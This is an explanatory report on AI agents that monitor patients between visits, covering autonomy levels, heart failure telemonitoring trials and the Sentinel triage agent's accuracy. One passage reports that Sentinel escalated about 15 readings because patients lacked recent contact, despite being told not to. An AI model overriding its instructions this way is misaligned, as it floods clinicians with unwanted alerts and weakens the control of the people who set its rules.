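# Oversight and accountability for AI agents that monitor patients

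## What are AI monitoring agents, and what do they do for patients?

AI monitoring agents are software that follows patients between medical visits. Each agent has a defined task, such as checking medicines or watching for problems after a hospital stay, and chooses its own steps to carry it out. It may look up records, send messages, alert a nurse or, in some designs, change part of the treatment. Recent agents run on a large language model, a program trained on text that can interpret clinical notes and write replies. AI monitoring agents extend remote patient monitoring (RPM), an older practice in which a health service collects data from patients outside the clinic and has people or software review it.

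### From a reading to a response

In an ordinary RPM programme, a patient at home steps on a connected scale or puts on a blood pressure cuff, and the device sends the reading to the clinic. The provider then uses the data to treat or manage the condition, according to *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring*, from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). For example, the provider might decide to adjust a blood pressure drug and phone the patient about it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for RPM in three parts: patient education and device setup, supply of the device, and treatment management (*OIG report recommends increased oversight of Medicare's reimbursement for remote patient monitoring*, from the law firm Nixon Peabody, 2024).

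About 43% of Medicare patients enrolled in remote patient monitoring did not receive all three parts of it, according to the American Hospital Association's (2024) summary of an earlier inspector general report. Some of them may have had a device at home but nobody using its readings to manage their treatment.

Staff cannot study every normal reading, so clinics commonly set thresholds, and software shows a nurse the patients whose readings cross them. Murj, a US company, released a platform of this type for heart failure and high blood pressure in August 2026. According to the company's statement in *Murj Remote Patient Monitoring Platform Now Available* (Hodson, 2026), one Texas cardiology practice used it to manage up to 373 blood pressure patients a month with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff.

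A simple threshold is cheap to run and predictable, but it uses very little information. Suppose the limit for systolic pressure, the upper of the two numbers, is 140. A patient whose pressure has been above 140 for years will set off an alert every morning, and the nurse will learn nothing new from it. No obvious limit would flag a body weight of 72 kg, but that weight may be an emergency for someone who weighed 67 kg two days ago. Programmers can write better rules, such as one based on the change in weight over three days, but somebody has to foresee each combination of facts that matters.

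### What an agent adds

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: works in several steps, with earlier results guiding later steps; uses outside tools or databases while it works; keeps a memory of the task; or coordinates several parts with delegated roles. A language model that only answers one medical question does not qualify.

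Sentinel, a triage agent from the US monitoring company AnsibleHealth, is a fairly pure example of an AI monitoring agent. In *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), it had 21 tools and received home readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight. For every reading, it fetched the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medicines, past encounters and earlier vital signs. It then chose what else to look up, opening clinical notes for 54% of the readings and summaries from other health providers for 29%. It made about ten lookups per reading on average, with more for cases it rated as emergencies (14.2) than for those it dismissed (8.7).

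The agent then gave the reading one of four labels, each with a deadline for staff:

- emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes
- urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours
- monitor: review within 14 days
- not an issue: do nothing

The agent also proposed a type of follow-up, such as teaching the patient, fixing the equipment or arranging a clinical review. Passing a case from an agent to a human clinician is called escalation.

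In one published case, an 87-year-old woman's weight reading was 72.05 kg, and most of the clinicians who reviewed it thought it was not an issue. The agent found that she had left hospital the day before, took a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed fluid), and had gained more than 5 kg in about two days. Her blood oxygen was also below its usual range. The agent labelled the reading urgent. Two physicians later re-examined the case with the agent's reasoning in front of them. One agreed, and the other called it an emergency. A rule on weight gain could also have caught such a steep rise, but the agent's lookups added the context a nurse needs to decide how quickly to act.

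This flexibility also means that an agent can depart from its instructions, because it interprets them, whereas a programmed rule does what its author wrote. Kim and colleagues told Sentinel not to escalate solely because nobody had been in touch with a patient lately. They then used two language models, one of them the model Sentinel runs on, to sort the 105 readings that Sentinel had rated more severely than the clinicians did. About 15 fell into a group in which weeks without clinical contact had driven the escalation.

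### One patient, three agents

A hypothetical 74-year-old patient has heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs and fluid tends to collect in the lungs and legs. She has just come home from hospital with a scale, a blood pressure cuff, a fingertip oxygen meter and a new list of medicines, and three AI agents monitor her.

The medication agent has the hardest job. Heart failure treatment uses four classes of drug, and clinicians raise the doses gradually over months, checking each step against kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure. In a statement carried by *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), the company Atman Health says that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries are on target doses of at least three of the classes. This low rate explains much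 of the interest in automating the work. Rahul Deo, the company's chief medical officer, says the work has stayed manual because one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm.

The diet agent asks what she eats and drinks, mainly to track her salt and fluid intake. The recovery agent tracks her weight, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathlessness, and checks that she has a follow-up appointment and transport to it.

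Together the three form a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a job and pass information to one another. Such a system often has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the tasks. If her weight goes up by 2 kg overnight, the orchestrator might have the medication agent check whether she has missed a diuretic dose, the diet agent check what she ate for dinner, and the recovery agent check whether she slept propped up on pillows. It would then combine the results for the nurse.

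A supervisory agent, in the stricter sense, checks other agents and stops them or calls a clinician when something looks wrong. The literature sometimes uses similar names for orchestrators, which direct the work of other agents. For example, Xu and colleagues describe systems for examining tissue slides in which a "supervisor agent" inspects the whole image and sends other agents to look closely at parts of it.

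### How much an agent may do alone

Agents differ most in the authority that people give them. Four levels cover the range.

| Level | What the agent does | After the 2 kg weight gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gathers facts and presents them | Shows the nurse the weight chart and a missed diuretic dose |
| Recommend | Proposes a course of action | Suggests that the nurse call today and that the physician review the diuretic |
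| Act after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Drafts the new prescription and holds it until the physician signs |
| Act alone and report | Acts within set limits, then tells the staff | Raises the dose for three days under a standing protocol and notifies the physician |

Published scales divide levels of autonomy slightly differently. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) starts with general explanation ("What is MRI?"), followed by extracting a medication list from a discharge note, and then judging whether a scan is appropriate for a given patient. At the top level, the system assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature, and there is no level for action without review.

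*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) places systems on a scale from A0, where a system only senses, predicts or relays data, to A3, where it carries out care-relevant actions within set rules and without immediate human confirmation. Alerts and recommendations both belong to A1 because a human still decides what to do.

A high level doesn't mean that an agent is sophisticated. Ragusa and colleagues point out that an advanced predictive model may only display its results on a dashboard, while a simple rule-based system in the home may trigger actions by itself. One agent can also have different levels for different actions. The 74-year-old's medication agent could send her a pill reminder without asking anybody but need a signature for every change of dose, so a hospital has to set the level for each action.

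### Who is in the chain

By the time a message from an agent changes what she swallows in the morning, a good many people and organisations have had a hand in it:

- the patient, who takes the readings and answers the questions
- her family, who may help with the devices and may spot a change before any sensor does
- the nurse, who receives most escalations
- the physician, who prescribes and who approves what the agents prepare
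- the hospital, which chooses the agents and sets their limits (the deployer)
- the agent vendor, which builds and sells the monitoring product (the manufacturer)
- the model developer, whose language model the vendor builds on
- the regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices

The vendor and the model developer are often different companies. For example, AnsibleHealth built Sentinel, but the version that Kim and colleagues tested ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the 74-year-old's three agents come from three vendors, even more companies are involved.

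### Counting hits and false alarms

Discussions of monitoring often use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true problems. Kim and colleagues' counts for Sentinel show how the three are related. In these counts, a case is flagged if the agent rated it urgent or emergency.

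| | Clinicians: needs action | Clinicians: no prompt action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flagged it | 92 | 52 | 144 |
| Agent did not flag it | 12 | 311 | 323 |
| Total | 104 | 363 | 467 |

Sensitivity is 88.5% (92 of 104) and specificity is 85.7% (311 of 363). Positive predictive value is 63.9% (92 of 144), so roughly one alert in three was a false alarm. The reference answer for each reading in this table is the majority view of three clinicians, and the researchers left out 33 readings on which all three disagreed. The figures therefore measure agreement with clinicians, not what later happened to the patients.

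Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common true problems are, which the other two measures do not show. In the table 22% of the readings needed action. Take the same sensitivity and specificity to a healthier group in which only 1% do. Out of 10,000 readings, 100 are true problems and the agent flags 88 of them. It also flags 14.3% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which comes to about 1,420. Only about 6% of the alerts are now real, although the agent is exactly as good as before. In general, with *p* as the share of readings that need action:

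positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A hospital that reads a vendor's accuracy figures needs to know *p* for the vendor's patients and for its own.

### How far real use has gone by late 2026

Conventional remote patient monitoring (RPM) is routine, at least in the United States. Medicare covered 55,000 RPM patients in 2019 and 570,000 in 2022. By 2024 the number was nearly 1 million, at a cost of $536 million, according to HHS OIG's *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare*. Europe also has programmes, such as HerzMobil, an Austrian app-based telemedicine programme for heart failure patients who have left hospital (Healthcare in Europe, *Heart failure*, 2026).

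AI is also now part of everyday work around the patient, including documentation, call centres, patient outreach and predictive models, according to Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails*, written for the American Medical Association. Some of these systems talk to patients. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, 3 December). In the pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. But it handles patients who call in, which is easier to set limits on than monitoring patients who do not.

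AI products that monitor patients also exist. Tom Health, the subject of PYMNTS's *AI Startup Tom Health Cuts ER Trips by 28%* (2026), uses AI in primary care to check in with chronically ill patients between visits, but the headline's figure is weak evidence that the product works. Kim and colleagues describe Sentinel as deployed in clinical production, but they tested it offline on past readings, and its output did not affect anyone's care during the study.

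Systems described in the research literature are more often prototypes. Ragusa and colleagues examined 93 systems for remote monitoring, assisted living and home robotics in papers from 2018 to early 2026. Of these, 67 (72%) only analyse, alert or recommend. Just over half had reached only a prototype or laboratory test, and 30 had reached a pilot or a trial with real users. Four were in sustained use: one each for cancer symptoms, chronic heart failure, breathing tests at home after a lung transplant, and residents of assisted-living communities. In all four, humans decide whether to act. Of the 22 systems that could prepare or take action themselves, seven had reached real users, but none was in sustained use. The review covers only published papers, so it will have missed commercial products, and the true number in use is surely higher than four. The tendency towards cautious designs is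 probably real, though, because other observers report it independently. Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical agents in November and found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective testing in routine practice. In April, the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) placed full automation of patient-facing interactions in the category of "proceeding with caution".

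Large fleets of cooperating agents are still mostly a proposal. Coordination among agents is one of the busiest research topics in the field, but Xu and colleagues find that work on healthcare agents remains concentrated in benchmarks and controlled evaluations. The multi-agent elder care systems that Ragusa and colleagues review offer reminders and alerts to caregivers but do not take charge of care. Even a single agent with real clinical authority is still some way off in the United States, where the federal research agency ARPA-H is funding a heart failure programme that aims to produce the first one with FDA authorisation. In Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Manesh Patel, a cardiologist and the technical lead of the consortium that will test the programme's agents, described AI in medicine as having "great promise but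 little proof". A hospital in December 2026 could probably buy something close to the 74-year-old's recovery agent, but it would have much more trouble finding all three agents working together and with a record of safe use.

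## Does remote monitoring improve patients' health?

Remote monitoring probably helps some patients with heart failure, but a service that only collects readings and passes them on doesn't seem to. Much of the best evidence comes from four large randomised trials. Three, Tele-HF, BEAT-HF and TIM-HF, showed no overall benefit, while the fourth, TIM-HF2, showed fewer deaths. In all four, human staff ran the monitoring with conventional software, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

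### Three trials with no overall benefit

The early trials were small and looked very promising. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several trials) found a 34% reduction in deaths, according to *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care*. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 19 to 46%. Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues had earlier run a trial at a single site that lowered the readmission rate by 44 percentage points, as they describe in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (2010). That trial relied on one highly skilled nurse, and they wanted to know whether an automated system could do as well in many clinics.

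The Tele-HF trial enrolled 1,653 patients at 33 US cardiology practices, all within 30 days of a hospital stay for heart failure. Half received usual care. The other half were asked to phone an automated line every day and answer questions about their symptoms and weight on the keypad. Practice staff reviewed the answers on weekdays, except holidays, and had to contact any patient whose answers crossed a preset limit. After 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or been readmitted to hospital, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care, a difference of 0.8 percentage points (confidence interval −4.0 to 5.6).

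One possible reason is that many patients never called or called less often over time. About 14% never called, and among the rest, the share who called at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last.

BEAT-HF addressed several of these weaknesses. The trial, reported by Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, covered 1,437 patients at six academic medical centres in California. The monitored group received a wireless scale and blood pressure monitor, teaching about heart failure before they left hospital, and nine scheduled coaching calls over six months. Nurses in a central call centre checked the readings daily and phoned patients whose readings crossed a limit. If the symptoms were worrying, the nurses told the patient to contact their own clinicians, and notified those clinicians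 too. Within 180 days, 50.8% of the monitored group and 49.2% of the usual care group were readmitted at least once. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how fast events happen in two groups, was 1.03 (0.88 to 1.20), where 1 means no difference.

BEAT-HF also produced an apparent benefit that was probably spurious. After statistical adjustment, mortality in the first 30 days was significantly lower in the monitored group. When Ong and colleagues checked when patients had died, they found that the difference came from deaths in hospital after randomisation, which home monitoring is unlikely to have prevented.

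The third trial, TIM-HF, had physicians in charge. Koehler, Winkler and colleagues (2011) enrolled 710 stable patients with badly weakened hearts and followed them for a median of 26 months (*Impact of remote telemedical management on mortality and hospitalizations in ambulatory patients*). The hazard ratio for death was 0.97 (0.67 to 1.41), which does not show a benefit. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* reports that two further trials, WISH and OSICAT, did not show one either.

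### The trial that found fewer deaths

TIM-HF2 ran in Germany from 2013 to 2018. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*, analysed 1,538 patients who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression. Each day, monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, blood oxygen and a self-rating of their health to a telemedical centre in Berlin. Physicians and nurses staffed the centre day and night. They could change a patient's medicines, send a physician to the home or arrange a hospital admission. A nurse also phoned each monitored patient once a month.

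The main outcome was the share of days lost to unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays or death. Monitored patients lost 17.8 days a year and the others lost 24.2, a ratio of 0.80 (0.65 to 1.00). The death rate was 7.9 per 100 patients per year with monitoring and 11.3 without, a hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.50 to 0.96). If that estimate is right, the centre prevented about one death for every 29 patients it monitored for a year.

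| Trial | Patients | Who responded to readings | Main outcome, monitored vs usual care | Hazard ratio for death (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 1,653 | Practice staff, weekdays | Death or readmission within 180 days: 52.3% vs 51.5% | 0.97 (0.73–1.30) |
| BEAT-HF | 1,437 | Nurses in a central call centre | Readmission within 180 days: 50.8% vs 49.2% | 0.88 (0.67–1.15) |
| TIM-HF | 710 | Physician-led centre, day and night | Death (see next column) | 0.97 (0.67–1.41) |
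| TIM-HF2 | 1,538 | Physician-led centre, day and night | Days lost per year: 17.8 vs 24.2 | 0.70 (0.50–0.96) |

Most of the gain came from survival. Days lost to unplanned cardiovascular admissions alone did not differ significantly (ratio 0.89, 0.74 to 1.07), although days lost to heart failure admissions did (0.80, 0.67 to 0.95). This makes some sense, because a monitoring centre also causes admissions. The Berlin staff arranged 57 unplanned cardiovascular ones. Koehler and colleagues counted days instead of admissions for this reason, expecting patients admitted early to have shorter stays.

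They also found a bias that can make monitoring look worse than it is. Staff who speak to patients every day hear about nearly every hospital stay, while those who see patients every three months miss some. The researchers found 262 unreported admissions in health insurance records, 248 of them in the usual care group. This bias does not affect BEAT-HF's null result, because Ong and colleagues took admissions from hospital and state records.

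The mortality result is less certain than it first appears. The analysis excludes 25 patients who were assigned to monitoring but never started it. During the year, 37 monitored patients left the trial early, compared with 15 in usual care. The researchers knew whether the patients who left early had survived, so they repeated the analysis, following everyone in the analysis set to day 393. The hazard ratio was then 0.74 (0.54 to 1.02), which is still encouraging but no longer statistically significant.

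Chance may also explain part of the contrast among the four trials, whose confidence intervals for death overlap widely. If the services in TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 had exactly the same true effect, a gap as large as the one observed would occur about one time in five. Pooling the four hazard ratios in the table, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives about 0.87 (0.75 to 1.02). This is only a rough estimate, since the services and follow-up periods differed, but it suggests a modest benefit or none. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention*, report that a Cochrane review of 17 trials found 20% fewer deaths and 30% fewer heart failure admissions in the first year. That result is somewhat more favourable, but the reduction in deaths is still well below the 34% from the early trials.

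### Was it the rapid response?

The usual explanation for TIM-HF2's success is that someone who could change the treatment did so quickly. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, credits the constant presence of clinicians, a planned response and a rapid increase in treatment when a patient got worse. According to the centre's records, staff received just over a million readings, reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times and made 3,546 changes to medicines, or about one change for every 290 readings. In Tele-HF, by contrast, a warning that arrived on Friday night could wait until Monday. Ong and colleagues list a similar weakness in BEAT-HF, whose call centre was not directly integrated with the practices treating the patients.

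TIM-HF is the main evidence against this explanation. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) reports that TIM-HF also had a centre with heart failure specialists on duty at all hours, but it did not reduce deaths. So a rapid response from physicians isn't enough by itself to reduce deaths.

The two trials had different patients, though. TIM-HF enrolled people in stable condition, some of whom had last got worse up to two years earlier. Monitoring seemed to help those who had recently been in hospital and were not depressed, and the researchers designed TIM-HF2 around that group. The subgroup result alone was weak evidence, especially since sources disagree about whether the analysis was planned. The TIM-HF2 paper says it was, while Spethmann and colleagues call it post hoc. TIM-HF2 is much better evidence because it recruited that subgroup and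 found the predicted benefit. But recruiting only that subgroup limits who the result applies to, and NEJM Journal Watch described the trial's population as "highly selected".

Patient selection can't be the full explanation either. Every patient in Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had just been in hospital, more recently than most of those in TIM-HF2, and monitoring did not help them. The explanation that best fits the four results is that monitoring helps only when patients are likely to get worse soon and staff can treat them when they do. Four trials are too few to prove this, and the difference in depression is hard to separate from the other differences between the trials.

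Differences in adherence may also help explain why the trials' results differed. In TIM-HF2, 97% of the monitored patients sent data on at least 70% of days, and staff contacted patients within 24 hours if their data went missing. BEAT-HF patients sent data on only about half of days. Secondary analyses have linked better adherence to better outcomes, but patients who are getting sicker may stop weighing themselves, which would produce the same link even if weighing did nothing. TIM-HF showed no benefit even though 81% of its patients met an adherence standard similar to TIM-HF2's.

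When the trials took place explains less than one might expect. TIM-HF2 was the most recent, but its patients did not start with better drug treatment than those in TIM-HF. About 92% took a beta blocker, a standard heart failure drug, compared with 93% in TIM-HF according to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*. Timing may matter more for BEAT-HF, because US hospitals were then facing financial penalties for readmissions and all six centres had already started programmes to reduce them. The usual care group therefore got quite good care, which made it harder for monitoring to show an advantage.

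Better measurements might also have helped. Ong and colleagues suggest that changes in weight and symptoms may not give enough warning before heart failure worsens. TIM-HF2 added heart tracings, oxygen levels and a blood test every three months that sorted patients into high and low risk. Implanted devices can provide even more data. In IN-TIME, a trial of 664 patients with implanted defibrillators, 3.0% of the monitored patients died compared with 8.2% of the others, according to Spethmann and colleagues. The device manufacturer, Biotronik, paid for the trial. Nurses also asked patients about abnormal readings and discussed treatment with physicians, so IN-TIME can't separate the effect of better measurements from the effect of the clinical response.

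It is still unclear exactly how the Berlin physicians kept patients alive. Koehler and colleagues think that raising doses of recommended drugs and adjusting diuretics at the right time produced much of the benefit. Yet at the end of the year the two groups were taking nearly the same kinds of drugs: 91% and 90% were on beta blockers, and 51% and 50% were on aldosterone antagonists, another standard class. Levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, had not fallen significantly further in the monitored group. The doses may have differed, or short changes in diuretics may have been enough to prevent a crisis without appearing in the final prescription list.

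A physician may not have to make every decision. Spethmann and colleagues describe INH, a German programme in which specialist nurses phoned patients, asked about the measurements they had taken themselves, helped them adjust their diuretics and arranged specialist care. The first phase, with 715 patients, showed no difference in the main outcome, which combined death and readmission, but there were fewer deaths. This suggests that what callers can get done for patients matters more than their profession.

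The main lesson for AI agents is that alerts need a prompt response. The 74-year-old woman with three agents has just left hospital, like the patients who benefited in TIM-HF2. Her recovery agent might spot a 2 kg weight gain at 3 a.m. more reliably than a tired nurse. But if nobody reads its message until the clinic opens on Monday, her care will be more like that in Tele-HF. How often agents judge such readings correctly is a separate question, but accuracy alone would not produce the benefit seen in TIM-HF2.

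### When the monitoring stopped

After a year, the Berlin centre switched off the monitoring, and Koehler and colleagues spent another 12 months following the 1,344 patients who had completed the trial. They found almost no difference between the groups in that second year. Patients who had been monitored lost 5.95% of days to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, and the others lost 6.64%. The ratio was 0.97 (0.78 to 1.21), though the paper's abstract misprints the 0.97 as 0.79. The hazard ratio for death was 0.92 (0.65 to 1.31).

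The simplest explanation is that monitoring works only while it continues. The monitored patients finished the first year with better self-care scores, after monthly lessons from nurses, but the improvement had no clear effect on their later outcomes. If teaching had been the main cause of the benefit, some of the benefit should have lasted.

The second-year sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, which weakens that conclusion. A second weakness is that the comparison included only patients who survived to the 12-month visit. Fewer monitored patients had died by then (57, against 85 in usual care), so more of the frail patients remained in the monitored group. That would make the monitored group look slightly worse in year two, even if monitoring still had some benefit.

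Over the two years combined, monitored patients still lost fewer days (ratio 0.79, 0.62 to 1.00). There were 129 deaths in the monitored group and 152 in the other group, but the hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.66 to 1.06) was not significant. The monitored patients seem to have kept part of their first-year gain without gaining any more.

Other long follow-ups have produced conflicting results. In TEMA-HF1, six months of monitoring made no difference to deaths 6.5 years later, although the follow-up included only 141 patients. The extended INH programme gave patients 18 months of nurse calls, and Spethmann and colleagues report lower mortality after ten years (33% against 40%). *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* (2025) found no reduction in deaths over 33 months after a 12-month programme. Among patients who died, those in the monitored group died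 about nine months earlier on average than those in the comparison group, possibly because they were sicker to begin with.

Health systems that buy monitoring in 90-day packages may end it while heart failure patients still need it, because these patients don't recover and leave the programme the way surgical patients do. No trial has established how long their monitoring should last, and Koehler and colleagues call for long-term studies in ordinary care to find out.

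### Medication, diet and recovery

Most monitoring programmes have more modest aims than preventing death, such as lowering blood pressure, improving the use of medicines or reducing days in hospital. *The Unfinished Ecosystem* (Ajagbe, 2026), a review of the wider field, reports improvements in hospital use or selected outcomes for many conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, childhood asthma and chronic lung disease. The size of the effects varies, and the evidence is more limited for outcomes such as death than for measures of the care process. The review is narrative, so it does not weigh every trial systematically, and Ajagbe works for a company, Safeguard Medix.

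For **medication**, Ajagbe counts high blood pressure among the strongest cases for monitoring, based on large retrospective cohorts (studies of the past records of patients who joined a programme). Patients' results improved in these studies, but people who join and stay in such programmes tend to be more motivated, and unusually high first readings often fall without treatment. In heart failure, INH improved adherence to medical therapy. TIM-HF2 shows that a monitoring team can change many prescriptions, but the drug lists were similar at the end of the year, so it is hard to say which changes helped.

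**Diet** is harder to isolate because programmes seldom change only what people eat. The BEAT-HF nurses taught patients to avoid salt, watch their fluids and take their medicines, then repeated the advice in coaching calls. Patients completed about two-thirds of the scheduled calls, and readmissions did not fall. A diet agent that mainly gives advice may not reduce readmissions either, at least in patients this sick. In diabetes, where diet affects the daily readings more directly, Ajagbe cites several programmes with improved results. Lower blood sugar is worthwhile, but it does not prove that patients will have fewer heart attacks or amputations, which take years to show up in a trial.

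The evidence for monitoring patients during **recovery** after a hospital stay is more mixed. Tele-HF and BEAT-HF both tested monitoring after discharge, and both had null results. *Comparative Effectiveness of Complex Telemedicine Support in Prevention of Hospitalizations and Mortality* reports better results from a smaller Australian trial, which randomised 164 patients. Each group had 11 unplanned readmissions in the first 30 days, but over about six months the monitored group had 21 and the other group had 41. More of the monitored patients also finished cardiac rehabilitation (39% against 18%). These results are encouraging, but larger trials have often failed to confirm good results from small trials of monitoring.

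Ajagbe reports that monitoring patients with wearable sensors after surgery is feasible at the bedside, and lists care after joint replacement among the areas where remote monitoring seems to help. Feasibility only means that the sensors work and that patients and staff will use them. A hospital that wants to know whether monitoring reduces complications or readmissions needs a trial that measures them.

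Remote monitoring does not always affect quality of life in the same way as survival or readmission. TIM-HF2 reduced deaths but did not significantly improve quality of life, perhaps because the trial excluded people with major depression and the remaining patients felt fairly well at the start. In BEAT-HF, monitored patients reported a better quality of life at six months than the control group (a mean score of 28.5 against 32.6, on a scale from 0 to 105 where lower is better), but they were readmitted just as often. Only 796 of the 1,437 patients answered that survey, and a table in the paper swaps the two scores, so the finding needs confirmation. A vendor's reports of happier patients or steadier readings may well be accurate, but a hospital can't infer from them that fewer patients will die or be readmitted.

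### What it costs

The only one of the four trials to reduce deaths used a lot of skilled labour. Four physicians and five nurses worked full-time in the Berlin centre during the day, seven days a week, and at night one physician was on site and another was on call at home. The centre monitored 765 trial patients for about a year each over nearly five years, an average of roughly 160 at a time, or about 18 per daytime staff member. The Texas practice in Murj's announcement had about 150 blood pressure patients per full-time post. The Texas patients were less sick, and the Berlin staff may have had other duties, but the comparison shows how different two services called "remote monitoring" can be.

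NIHR Evidence's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, an independent UK appraisal of TIM-HF2, calls the results persuasive but expects the service to be expensive. It notes that the trial described usual care in too little detail to predict how the programme would perform in the UK, and suggests testing parts of the programme there and measuring the cost. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory health insurance covers, made telemonitoring a standard benefit in 2020 for high-risk patients with a weakened heart.

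Economic studies have not established whether remote monitoring pays for itself. A review described by Ajagbe found little consistency in their methods. Some studies count only what the insurer pays, others count the provider's costs, and few include the time clinicians spend on alerts and administration. Which costs are included can change the result. At one Portuguese hospital, remote pacemaker checks were cheaper than visits once the researchers included the cost of transporting patients. A Spanish and Norwegian study found costs to family caregivers that conventional analyses leave out.

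AI agents could change this calculation by doing some of the 38,694 case reviews that the Berlin staff did by hand. Koehler and colleagues expected to need AI to extend the service to more patients. The savings would depend on how much of the clinicians' work agents could replace without losing the benefit, and nobody has yet repeated TIM-HF2 with agents replacing some of the staff.

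## How accurate are AI agents at monitoring patients?

In tests on past records, AI agents have judged patients' readings about as well as clinicians do, with far fewer false alarms than simple alarm rules. Those tests did not measure whether using the agents improved patients' health. The most detailed evidence on home monitoring is about Sentinel, AnsibleHealth's triage agent. ICUGuardian, a research system, monitors patients in intensive care, and Hippocratic AI's agents phone patients at home. Researchers counted errors differently for each system, so the accuracy figures don't show which system is most accurate.

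### Sentinel: 500 readings from one day

Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on 500 readings that 340 patients had sent from home on one weekday in 2026. The patients lived in 25 US states, their average age was 70, and about a third had heart failure. There were 228 blood pressure readings, 195 blood oxygen readings and 77 weights. For each reading, Sentinel, running on Claude Opus 4.6, looked up the patient's records as they stood when the reading arrived, then assigned one of four labels, from emergency to not an issue.

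Three physicians and three nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat) graded the same readings on the same scale. Three of the six graded each reading without seeing the agent's label or one another's grades. The grade that at least two of them chose became the reference answer, and only the 467 readings with such a majority were counted.

Sentinel correctly labeled 23 of the 24 emergencies. The table below compares Sentinel with two conventional systems on all the readings that needed action within a day, including emergencies. One system used fixed limits, and the other compared each reading with the patient's values over the previous 30 days.

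| | Sentinel | Fixed limits | Patient's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 104 readings that needed action | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| Left alone, of 363 other readings | 311 | 215 | 341 |
| False alarms | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Share of alerts that were true problems | 64% | 41% | 46% |

The fixed limits were the most sensitive. They flagged all 24 emergencies, but only as urgent, because they had no higher level. Sentinel missed ten more readings that needed action but raised 96 fewer false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many alerts the staff can handle. The system based on each patient's own range did badly because it treated a dangerous value as normal if the patient had it every day.

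Sentinel was less reliable at choosing the exact level, matching the clinicians' majority on 69% of readings. It called 56 readings emergencies, and the majority agreed on only 23 of them. Sentinel and the clinicians had the same written guidelines, which favoured the emergency label when an immediate safety risk was possible but uncertain. Sentinel may have applied that rule more literally than the clinicians did.

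The emergency result is also imprecise because it rests on only 24 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies caught runs from about 80% to 99%, so the agent could plausibly miss as many as one in five or as few as one in a hundred.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran Sentinel five times on each of another 100 readings. It gave the same label all five times for 83 of them and was least consistent about which readings were urgent. The clinicians also varied when they graded 20 of their own readings repeatedly. They gave the same answer every time for 76% of the readings on average, and individual clinicians ranged from 55% to 95%.

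Processing the 500 readings cost $172.36, a mean of about $0.34 each, which the paper's abstract mislabels as a median. Sentinel took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading. At 1,000 readings a day, the language model would cost about $124,000 a year, not including infrastructure or the clinicians who oversee the agent and respond to its alerts.

### Did it beat the clinicians?

Kim and colleagues write that Sentinel outperformed every individual clinician at catching emergencies. They write the same about readings that needed action, but in their own results one nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 of these (95%), compared with 91% for Sentinel. However, that nurse practitioner also rated a third of all readings too high and caught only one of eight emergencies.

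The method behind the claim about emergencies needs a closer look. To score a clinician, the researchers took the readings on which the other two graders agreed and treated their shared answer as correct. They scored Sentinel on the same readings. By this method, the clinicians caught 24 of 40 emergencies (60%) and Sentinel caught 39 of 40 (97.5%).

Those 40 emergencies, however, came from only 24 readings. A reading that all three graders called an emergency counted three times, once for each grader, and always as a hit. A reading that only two called an emergency counted once, as a miss for the third. The published totals are possible only with eight unanimous emergencies and 16 on which the graders split two to one (8 × 3 + 16 = 40). In all 16 "misses", one clinician disagreed with two colleagues, and nobody followed up the patients to find out who was right. The 60% mainly reflects how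 little the clinicians agreed on what an emergency is. One used the label for fewer than 1% of readings and another for 16%.

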